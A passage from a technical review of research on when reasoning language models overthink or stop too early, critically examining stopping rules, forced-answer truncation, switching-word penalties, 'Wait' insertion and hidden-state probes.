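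Tu and colleagues describe the signal behind their method as the remaining difficulty of the problem, but they trained it to predict how many more tokens the model would write. If a model already has the answer and writes another 2,000 tokens checking it, that point counts as difficult in the training data. The signal therefore estimates how long the model will continue, which may be much longer than the problem requires.

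### The claimed gain of up to 21 per cent

Caldarella and colleagues make the stronger claim that models often abandon correct answers they have already reached. They used six benchmarks to test five models that reason about images and text. Stopping each chain of reasoning at the first point where cutting it off gave a correct answer raised accuracy by "up to 21%" according to their abstract, and by 23.3 points in one case in the main text. Accuracy also rose for two text-only models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, stopping this way raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent.

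The rule's gain over the ordinary model equals the rate of harmful overthinking by definition, so it is not separate evidence of harm. The rule gets a question right whenever the answer is right at any cut, including the end of the chain. The gain is therefore the share of chains that were right at some cut but wrong at the end. For VL-Rethinker on the MMStar benchmark, ordinary accuracy was 63.0 per cent and the rule scored 76.7 per cent, so the gain and the harm rate were both 13.7 points.

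Like the earlier ideal rule, this one uses the correct answer, so lucky guesses inflate its gain. Suppose a model guesses independently on a four-option question at five cuts, the last of which is the end of the chain. Its final accuracy is 25 per cent, but the chance that it guesses right at least once is

$$1 - 0.75^5 = 76.3\%.$$

In this example, the rule appears to gain 51 points, and 51 per cent of chains count as harmful overthinking. Luck adds less per cut in real chains, because a model tends to repeat its answer at neighbouring cuts. But the real chains also offer more chances for a lucky answer. Qwen3's chains on GPQA-Diamond averaged 125 pieces.

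Scores without any reasoning provide a check that doesn't depend on choosing the best cut. On MMStar, VL-Rethinker scored 62.7 per cent with no reasoning and 63.0 with its full chain, so reasoning had almost no average effect, yet the best-cut rule still scored 13.7 points higher than the full chain. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning raised Qwen3's score from 37.0 per cent to 55.8, even though the rule suggested a large loss.

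Caldarella and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the harm is real. The main one is that the harm rate was higher on questions with free-form answers (0.24) than on multiple-choice questions (0.11). If lucky guesses explained the losses, multiple-choice questions should have the higher rate, because a guess among four options often succeeds.

This is good evidence that blind guessing among listed options is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against wavering, because a model can waver between two answers, such as five or six bricks in a picture, even when the question lists no options. The two formats also contain different questions. The largest losses were on hard benchmarks, where the models were less accurate to begin with and so probably more prone to wavering.

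They also repeated the test with different random seeds, wordings of the forced-answer request and answer extractors. The ranking of questions by where the first right answer appeared stayed much the same, which would not happen if the answers were purely random. However, some of this stability would come from questions that a model can answer immediately and questions that it never answers correctly, since the analysis sets the first appearance for the latter to the full length of the chain. The stable ranking also doesn't show that a model would consistently lose the right answer later in the chain.

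The most concrete evidence comes from the text of the reasoning chains, two of which appear to show a model reaching a correct answer and then replacing it with a wrong one. In one, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then claimed to see only two missing on the right and changed its answer to five. In the other, it had an angle of 65 degrees, made an arithmetic mistake while continuing and finished with 61.

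A judge model sorted 4,842 harmful chains by type of error and found mostly visual and logical mistakes and few calculation errors. But it had no category for lucky guesses, and it was instructed to choose the best available label even in ambiguous cases. The "logical" category included changes of answer that no new evidence justified, and a switch between two guesses would also fit that description. The examples show that harmful overthinking happens, but the judge's counts don't show how many of the 4,842 chains contain it.

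The gains on AIME 2025 are hard to attribute to blind guessing, because the exam's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen3 rose from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent, but those percentages can't come from a single run on the exam's 30 problems. They match 7 and 11 out of 12, so the difference may be four reasoning chains.

A stopping rule that didn't use the correct answer did not improve accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, which cut the average chain from 17.2 pieces to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent. Added to the accuracy figures, these rates imply that 82.7 per cent of the shortened chains were right at some cut, compared with 76.6 per cent of the full ones. That is impossible if the shortened chains are the beginnings of the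 full ones, because the full chains would include the same correct cuts. The reported rise is therefore unreliable unless the comparison used different chains.

### Sixteen answers at every cut

Sampling the forced answer many times at each cut reduces the role of luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, calling the method Step-wise Truncation Probing. They collected 16 chains from each of six models on each of 963 questions, for a total of 92,448 chains. They cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut.

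Let $P(k)$ be the share of the 16 answers that are right at cut $k$, and $L(k)$ the number of tokens the model has written by then. Let $k^*$ be the earliest cut with the highest share of right answers, and $n$ the end of the chain. The two measures are

$$\text{Overthinking Ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{Accuracy Degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n).$$

The Overthinking Ratio is the share of tokens that follow the best cut. Accuracy Degradation is the fall in accuracy from that cut to the end of the chain. If a 4,000-token chain first reaches its best accuracy of 90 per cent at token 1,000 and ends at 80 per cent, its Overthinking Ratio is 75 per cent and its Accuracy Degradation is 10 points.

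| Test | Tokens after the best cut | Accuracy lost from the best cut |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 points |

MATH-500 had the most wasted tokens and the smallest loss of accuracy. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.33). A method that shortens reasoning chains may therefore save many tokens without correcting many answers.

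Even with 16 answers per cut, the measured share of right answers is noisy, and choosing the cut with the highest share makes that noise look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 50 per cent at each of 20 cuts. Each measured share will typically be off by about 12 points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 73 per cent. The chain will therefore seem to lose about 23 points although its accuracy has not changed. The effect is smaller when answers are almost always right or almost always wrong.

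Guan and colleagues recalculated the average loss using only some of the 16 answers per cut. It was 11.07 points with four answers, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all sixteen. This decline closely matches sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A rough extrapolation to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, so noise may account for roughly 2 of the 9. The remaining 7 points still depend on picking each chain's best moment in hindsight.

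Another of their calculations limits that hindsight by choosing the best single token cap for each question and applying it to all 16 chains, so a lucky stretch in one chain has little effect. Accuracy was about 76 per cent with the shared cap, compared with 72.3 per cent for full chains and about 81 per cent when each chain could be stopped separately. The apparent gain from ideal stopping thus fell from about 9 points to less than 4. The shared cap is still chosen using the correct answers, which inflates its gain, but it also misses real losses when chains for the same question go wrong at different points.

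These results help explain why ideal stopping gained only about two points for Zhou, Rong and Lin, who used MATH-500. Guan and colleagues found an average loss of 1.83 points on the same test. Both teams tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using different versions of the experiment, and the 2.82-point loss that Guan and colleagues found for it is close to the 2.5-point gain that Zhou, Rong and Lin report.

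Changing only the test, from MATH-500 to GPQA-Diamond, raised the average loss from 1.83 to 16.98 points, so the task can account for most of the gap between the two-point ceiling and the 20-point gains. But the task also changes how much luck matters. The models answered about 95 per cent of MATH-500 questions correctly and 63 per cent of GPQA-Diamond questions, which have only four options. Less certain answers leave more room for both lucky guesses and real losses. Guessing among options can't explain the 12-point loss on LiveCodeBench, but a model that writes a new program at each cut may succeed at one and fail at the next even if its understanding of the problem hasn't changed.

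Researchers could return to the point where each chain first reached the right answer and sample both new forced answers and new continuations. This would help show whether the first right answer was lucky or the further reasoning did harm. If the forced answers were mostly right and the continuations mostly wrong, the further reasoning would be causing the errors.

In the data from Guan and colleagues, larger models in the same family lost fewer answers but wasted about the same share of their tokens. The loss was 13.4, 9.5 and 8.9 points for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, while the share of tokens after the best cut was 67, 65 and 69 per cent. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the loss fell from 9.1 to 5.6 points and the share of tokens after the best cut rose from 71 to 74 per cent. These shares are no evidence that the larger models had learned to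 stop sooner. Part of the smaller loss may reflect higher accuracy, since there is less room for noise when answers are nearly always right.

### Whether falling curves follow the same chains

Caldarella and colleagues plot the probability that a chain of reasoning stays correct after its first right answer. It falls to about 20 per cent after roughly 100 further steps, which suggests that models rarely keep a right answer. But the curve can mislead if finished chains drop out of it, because its later points would then cover only the chains still running.

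The averages Caldarella and colleagues report differ from what the curve suggests. Of the ordinary chains, 66.5 per cent ended with a right answer, and another 10.1 per cent reached one but ended with a wrong one. So about 87 per cent of the chains that ever had a right answer ended with one. The average chain had only 17 pieces, so if the curve leaves out chains once they finish, its far end describes a few unusually long ones. Caldarella and colleagues don't specify whether finished chains stay in the calculation. The curve may also count a chain as lost after its first wrong answer, even if it later returns to the right one.

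Guan and colleagues plot how often accuracy rises or falls from one cut to the next. Most later steps leave accuracy unchanged. Among those that change it, falls become more common relative to rises, and outnumber rises in some later stretches. Each comparison is within one chain, so it is stronger evidence than a plot of average accuracy. But only long chains reach the later cuts, so the trend could be due to harder questions rather than reasoning that gets worse with length. The plot also counts changes without showing their size, and some of them will be sampling noise.

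Zhou, Ling and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait" and tested them on the same problems at every token budget. On 60 AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model R1-32B gained 3.2 points per 500 tokens up to 2,000 tokens and only 0.1 points between 8,000 and 12,000. On MATH-500, the best budget ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

The decline after the peak is harder to interpret. R1-32B's fall of 0.9 points on AIME is about half a problem, although the study describes one deterministic chain per problem, which should change the score only by whole problems. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 55.6 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

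Zhou, Ling and colleagues also conclude that after about 7,000 tokens on AIME, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their counts can't be correct as described. From 1,000 tokens onward, they list 142 changes to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one, a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems. The number of changes to a wrong answer also grows when counting starts later, though a later start should only leave changes out. In the accuracy table, R1-32B keeps improving until 12,000 tokens.

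To show that the added "Wait" wasn't responsible for the decline in accuracy, the researchers also looked at long chains that R1-32B produced without it. Accuracy fell from 54.2 per cent for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3 per cent for chains of 12,000 to 16,000. But the longer chains may have come from harder problems, which could explain this decline.

Their reading of individual chains is more useful. They examined 80 cases in which R1-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one, and judged that in 54 it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then wrote that it might have counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. In 16 other cases the model tried a second method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 its text was repetitive or unfocused. Because only failures were selected, the cases show how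 models lose right answers but not how often.

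## Experiments on reasoning that ends or changes course too early

A model can also underthink by abandoning a promising line of reasoning or by ending its reasoning before it reaches a correct answer. Researchers test for the first problem by discouraging the model from switching approaches, and for the second by preventing it from stopping.

### Dropping a promising line of thought

Wang and colleagues found that models changed course 418 per cent more often in wrong responses than in right ones. The models might have been abandoning good ideas, or they might have misunderstood the problem and tried one bad idea after another.

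To tell these apart, the researchers had a language model split each response wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. Two reasoning models were then given each piece, along with the problem and the correct answer, and scored their confidence out of 2 that the piece could lead to that answer. A piece counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. More than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct piece.

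That figure is less reliable than it looks because the judges make mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked them on 90 lines of thought with known outcomes, and they wrongly passed 18.2 per cent of those that had ended in a wrong answer. If such mistakes are independent, a response with six worthless lines of thought has a $1 - 0.818^6$, or 70 per cent, chance of containing at least one that the judges pass. Mistakes within one response are probably related, which would lower this number, but many responses contain far more than six lines of thought. The check also used the last line of thought in each response, where a judge can often compare a stated answer with the correct one, so earlier ones are probably harder to judge.

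Wang and colleagues turned these judgments into an underthinking score. For a wrong response of $L$ tokens whose first correct piece ends at token $c$, the score is $1 - c/L$, the share of the response written after that piece. A response with no correct piece scores zero, and a model's score is the average over all its wrong responses. In the leading example, the first correct piece ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 0.946. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.0 per cent and QwQ-32B-Preview 65.0 per cent, but these averages cover only 8 and 16 wrong responses, respectively. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 58.8 per cent against 48.3 for QwQ-32B-Preview. A single mistaken judgment near the start of a long response can also bring that response's score close to 1, so these scores are poor evidence about whether better models underthink less.

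### Penalizing changes of course

If models abandon good ideas, making them persist should raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues lowered the model's raw score for words such as "alternatively" by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. This divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a 20 per cent chance of it coming next drops to about 1.2 per cent.

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four other open models, all from 2025. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 in both studies.

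| Model | Study | Without penalty | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Wang and colleagues | 38.3% | 44.1% | +5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wang and colleagues | 61.4% | 64.1% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 73.8% | 74.8% | +1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Peng and colleagues | 27.5% | 30.4% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | 60.4% | 62.5% | +2.1 |
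| Qwen3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 62.1% | 58.3% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Peng and colleagues | 67.1% | 67.5% | +0.4 |

Six of the seven models improved, most of them only slightly. Qwen3-8B got 9 fewer answers right out of 240, which could be chance. In DeepSeek-R1's responses, the penalty cut the number of switching words from 13.8 to 5.7, but accuracy rose by only one point, so most of the changes of course it prevented had probably not been causing wrong answers. QwQ-32B-Preview gained much more from a smaller cut, from 16.1 to 13.9. Wang and colleagues had tuned the penalty on that model, which may explain some of its larger gain.

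DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.4 per cent, slightly below its normal result, when the prompt included the instruction "don't give up halfway".

Peng and colleagues also tested a stronger form of suppression that makes words such as "wait" almost impossible throughout the chain. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 5.4, 6.3 and 11.2 points on three of the models they tested and rose by 0.4 points on Qwen3-32B. The method blocks checking as well as changes of approach, but the losses suggest that some of these interruptions lead to correct answers the model would otherwise miss.

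Peng and colleagues therefore trained models to persist with a line of thought only when doing so helps. They found the points where a model changed course, gave it the question and the line of thought it had just left, and made it continue to an answer with the switching words suppressed. If that answer was right, they trained the model to prefer this continuation to what it had originally written. Across four tests, average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points and chains became 19 to 35 per cent shorter. The trained models could still leave a bad idea. When two of them had to start from a line of thought that another model had judged wrong, the smaller recovered in 20.3 per cent of cases, up from 13.2 before training, and the larger in 26.6 per cent, up from 23.5.

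This training addresses both wrong answers and overlong reasoning, because the procedure requires the new continuation to be right but doesn't require the original chain to have been wrong. Much of the reduction in length may therefore come from chains that would eventually have reached the right answer anyway.

### Wrong chains that passed through a right answer

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, used forced answers instead of the judges that Wang and colleagues had used. They gave two 1.5-billion-parameter models 5,000 problems from the MATH training set, with four attempts at each. They examined wrong responses only for problems where all four attempts had failed. After each segment of the chain, they sampled ten forced answers. The share of correct answers estimates stop-now accuracy at that point.

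Many of the wrong responses had passed through points where this share was high. To see how many could be repaired, An and colleagues cut each chain at the first point where all ten answers were right, sampled four endings from there and kept a correct one if there was one. This repaired 15.6 per cent of the wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7.8 per cent of those from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview.

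Requiring ten right answers out of ten removes most lucky guesses, but some can still get through because the search tries many cuts. Some failures may also have been chains that had found the answer but hit the 8,192-token cap. Even so, most of the wrong responses could not be repaired. DeepScaleR, the more accurate of the two models, had half the other's share of repairable failures. This could mean that it abandons fewer good ideas, or only that the problems it still fails are harder.

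A forced answer can only reveal a solution that is already available, so these repaired chains are better described as harmful overthinking, and An and colleagues also use the term overthinking. Forced answers would miss a promising line of reasoning that still needs 500 tokens of algebra, but the continuations that Peng and colleagues sampled could reveal it. To measure underthinking with these continuations, researchers would have to apply the procedure only to wrong responses and compare the results with fresh attempts from the question alone, since a model may succeed by starting the problem over.

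### Closing the chain too soon

OptimalThinkingBench has a hard half meant to detect underthinking, in addition to the easy half that showed how many tokens models waste. Aggarwal and colleagues started with 100 kinds of generated puzzle and four sets of maths problems. They kept a task only if the small Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B without thinking by more than 10 points. This left 11 kinds of puzzle, with 50 questions each, and 60 competition maths problems.

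| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Average tokens with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 29.2% | 13,072 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 47.7% | 13,858 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 18.9% | 55.5% | 12,057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 58.3% | 14,035 |

The large gains from thinking are partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. The gains show how much accuracy models lose on such problems when they skip the reasoning chain. In one kind of failure, a model without thinking wrote that it was using a systematic search to find the shortest path through a maze, then took the first plausible route. Because the benchmark measures only accuracy, it cannot show whether a thinking model that gets a question wrong after 13,000 tokens stopped too soon.

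Experiments that shorten the chains give more direct evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a token-saving method, and five lost accuracy on the hard half. Qwen3-8B trained with L1, a method that adds a length term to the reward, used 4,867 tokens instead of 13,858, and its accuracy fell from 47.7 to 34.6 per cent. Many of the removed tokens had been useful. The exception was AdaptThink, which raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 23.6 to 25.4 per cent.

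The opposite intervention keeps a model reasoning after it tries to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of long reasoning. Whenever the model was about to write the end-of-thinking token, their software blocked the token and added the word "Wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 per cent. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, lists two, four and six blocked stops.

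If a model does better when it cannot stop, some of its chains must have ended too early. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two more right answers. Adding "Wait" also suggests to the model that something may be wrong, as well as giving it more time to reason. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, and it gives an example in which the answer alternates between right and wrong. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the other half of the method, which cuts chains off at a fixed length. Cutting lowers accuracy at small budgets, so a plot of accuracy against length slopes upward even if adding "Wait" helps little.

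### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) measured how much models reason on puzzles that become harder as pieces are added, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, the number of thinking tokens rose with the size of the puzzle up to a point that differed between models. Beyond that point, in most of the experiments, the models failed and used fewer thinking tokens, although they were well below their token limits.

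This looks like underthinking, but token limits could play a part. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens a move, the list for fifteen disks would need more than 300,000 tokens. A model might stop reasoning far below the limit because the full list would not fit.

Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the tests included starting positions from which this is impossible. The correct answer in those cases is that no solution exists, and longer reasoning would not have helped. The objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

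*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models implicitly recognized that they could not finish and reduced their effort. The token counts are compatible with this, but they would look the same if the models had never learned to write reasoning chains suited to puzzles of that size. Making the models continue from where they stopped would help to settle whether they gave up too early. If accuracy stayed near zero, stopping had not reduced it. The three models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

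### When stopping early is right

Wang and colleagues cite tests on puzzles from American public radio in which reasoning models wrote "I give up" partway through and then answered incorrectly. They class this as underthinking. But if a model had no realistic chance of solving the puzzle, giving up was sensible, and the better criticism is that it still gave an answer.

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's failure can be predicted early enough to avoid wasted reasoning. They ran four open reasoning models on about 120 competition problems and counted phrases that express confidence, such as "I think that's it", and doubt, such as "I might be wrong". Near the end of the reasoning chain, answers were always wrong when doubtful phrases dominated and right in 80 to 98 per cent of cases when confident phrases did. The balance of phrases also helped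 predict the outcome much earlier, and for GPT-oss-20B it separated successes from failures 2 per cent of the way through the chain.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on each model's internal state after it had read the question but before it wrote any reasoning. The classifiers were 97 to 99 per cent accurate at predicting whether the model would solve the problem. That is surprisingly high, because the question contains no sign of a slip that the model will make thousands of tokens later. The test sets were small, with at most about 24 problems in each split, and the models produced one deterministic chain per problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may partly detect the general difficulty of a question. Classifiers given only the question's source or surface features of its text did substantially worse.

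Either signal can trigger an early stop, after which the model gives a short outline of a possible approach. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, and the models declined to give a full answer to 63 to 100 per cent of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. The reported token reductions of 62.7 to 93.6 per cent cover only the failed questions, with output capped at 4,096 tokens, and use the better of the two signals for each model.

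Without this outside help, none of the four models declined any question it failed, even when Zhang and colleagues used a system prompt that told the models to admit when a problem was beyond them. Even when the software wrote the admission for it, GPT-oss-20B sometimes began the outline, then rejected it and returned to solving the problem. These models contained the information needed to predict failure, but it did not lead them to stop.

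A model should also stop early when a question lacks a necessary premise. If a question gives a train's departure and arrival times but not the distance, no amount of reasoning will yield its speed. Once the model notices the gap, it can correctly say that the speed can't be determined, and further reasoning is overthinking. According to *Inducing Overthink* (2026), Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models tend to reason in loops on such questions instead of declining to answer. Prompts may work better here than on hard maths. The system prompt that failed for Zhang and colleagues was adapted from one that other researchers had found effective on sets that included underspecified and outdated questions.

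### Both errors in one model

The same model can overthink an easy question and underthink a hard one. QwQ-32B-Preview gave 13 solutions to 2 plus 3, but it abandoned a sound approach to a competition problem after 411 tokens.

Models reason longer on harder questions. On OptimalThinkingBench, Qwen3-8B used about nine times as many tokens on the hard half as on the easy half, Claude Sonnet 4 about 20 times as many, and GPT-OSS-120B about 32 times as many. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens on problems they solved near the limit of their ability as on the rest. The adjustment did not improve with size among the Qwen3 models. The 1.7-, 8- and 235-billion-parameter versions all used between seven and nine times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones.

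Some of this adjustment seems to depend on a question's surface features. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models wrote much longer chains for easy questions with numerical answers than for other easy questions, even when the questions asked for simple facts. The models also wrote longer chains for engineering questions than for history questions, with no matching gain in accuracy. But prompting could make them more selective. Asking Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their tokens by 23 per cent on easy questions but by only 6 per cent on hard ones, where accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

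A poor estimate of difficulty could explain why a model writes 1,500 tokens about the length of a steel rod or stops too soon on a hard problem, but it doesn't explain why a model changes course often. QwQ-32B-Preview spent 7,681 tokens on the problem it failed, so it was hardly treating the problem as easy. It failed to judge which of its 25 lines of thought were worth pursuing.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate reasoning length, and that this best length gets shorter as models become more capable. A model trained on another model's reasoning chains, as s1 and the R1-Distill models were, may therefore have learned a stopping point that suits the teacher model better than itself.

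## What a model's internal states show about being finished

A reasoning chain shows when a model stopped, but not what information the model had when it continued reasoning. Researchers look for that information in the model's internal states, also called hidden states or activations. These are lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer produces for every token. The last layer's list determines the probability of each possible next token.

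A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for correctness, researchers collect hidden states from points where they know whether the answer is right, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ fits those known results. The model doesn't change, and it never receives the probe's output.

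### Whether the current answer is right

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open reasoning models to predict whether the answers stated during a model's reasoning were correct. They split each chain of thought wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each piece and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged pieces without an answer into the nearest piece that had one. The probes made each prediction from the hidden state at the piece's last token.

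The label therefore describes the model's current answer, not its final one. The probe thus estimates roughly how accurate the model would be if it stopped now, whereas a forecast of the final answer cannot be used to decide when to stop. The probe's estimate also limits how much accuracy can be lost by stopping. If 90 per cent of answers are right at the points where the probe gives 0.9, stopping there loses at most 10 points of accuracy, even if further reasoning would have corrected every wrong answer.

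Zhang and colleagues measured how well the probes rank answers using the AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on the elementary problems of GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the actual share of right answers, which was 0.03 for this model on MATH. They summarize their results as AUCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1, but the AUC on the logic questions was lower than that, and several AIME probes had larger calibration errors, up to 0.14.

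To test early stopping, they cut this model's chains on MATH at the first stated answer that the probe scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24 per cent of the tokens, with accuracy at 88.2 per cent compared with 88.6 for full chains. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19 per cent without lowering accuracy. Stopping every chain after the same number of stated answers was less accurate, at about 82.5 per cent compared with 87.4 for the probe at the same length. Stopping early with the probe did not raise accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that models rarely abandon a right answer on such problems.

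The probes transferred poorly to other kinds of problem. A probe trained on MATH worked just as well on GSM8K, but its AUC fell to 0.63 on the logic questions, and its probabilities on AIME were off by 28 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues report that probes work better on larger models, with the probe on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeding an AUC of 0.9 on AIME. That test set had only 104 stated answers from 25 problems. Larger models also give more right answers, which improves some measures regardless of what the probe has learned. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If a share $q$ of answers is right, always forecasting $q$ scores $q(1-q)$. The table compares the probes with that constant forecast, using the share of right answers that Zhang and colleagues list for each model.

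| R1-Distill-Qwen model | Test | Right answers | Constant forecast | Probe | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 64% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 31% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 76% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 40% |
| 32B | GSM8K | 84% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 1.5B | MATH | 68% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 44% |
| 7B | MATH | 80% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 32B | MATH | 84% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% |

On GSM8K the improvement is greater for the two larger models, but on MATH it shrinks with size. So the results don't consistently show a clearer signal in larger models, though the calculation is rough because the share of right answers in the test data may differ slightly from the listed share. Training may matter more than size. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, did much worse than one on the reasoning model of the same size, though this is only one pair.

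The probes also predicted whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Their accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a piece and peaked at 79 per cent. But about 77 per cent of this model's stated answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probes at their best. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also points out that a probe may detect what the chain is about to state, which can differ from what the model will finally conclude.

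### Whether the text shows the same thing

A probe could succeed even if the model's internal states held no information about correctness beyond what is in the text. If a chain of thought has reached the same answer three times by different methods, anyone reading it would expect that answer to be right. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compare the probe with stopping after a fixed number of answers, but not with a classifier that reads only the text.

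Kirin (2026) made that comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". The probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right, and only included responses that had not yet stated an answer. This is continue accuracy, so the result is limited evidence about when to stop, but the controls apply to any probe.

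On the first set of questions, the probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens of text scored 0.770, so the probe's result doesn't show that the model's internal states contained information missing from the text.

Question difficulty also explained part of the result. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin combined the token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps needed. This combination had an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the probe alone. Adding the probe to the combination raised the AUC to 0.734, but the interval for the gain, −0.006 to +0.109, includes zero.

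Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty. The probe scored the right response higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so it had picked up something about the reasoning itself. A classifier based on word frequencies did about as well, at 75 per cent. In most pairs, the wrong response also stated its answer sooner, and in the rest the probe did no better than chance, so it may mainly have been detecting that the model was about to answer early. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53 per cent, which is consistent with chance.

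These results come mostly from one small model answering one kind of question, and from early in its chain of thought. They don't rule out that hidden states add information beyond the text when a model has just stated an answer. Whether the information comes from the hidden states or the text hardly matters for saving tokens, but it does matter for the claim that a model has a sense of being finished that its text doesn't reveal.

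### Learned exits against a fixed budget

If the text and the forced answers contain much of the same information, a simpler rule might do as well as a probe. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared several kinds of stopping rule in 15 combinations of model and test. The simplest rule cut every chain at the same length. Others stopped when a single signal was high enough, such as the model's confidence in a forced answer or the agreement between successive forced answers. A learned rule combined eight features, including confidence, agreement, the number of tokens so far and the frequency of words such as "wait".

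Before use, each rule had to pass a test on questions with known answers. A rule passed if the results showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that stopping early would lose no more than 5 per cent of all questions. A question counted as lost if the full chain led to a correct answer and the shortened one did not. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved in eight of the combinations.

| Test and model | Fixed length | Single signals | Learned rule |
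|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 19.8 | 45.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3 | 10.2 | 28.7 |
| MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9 | 9.7 | 18.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
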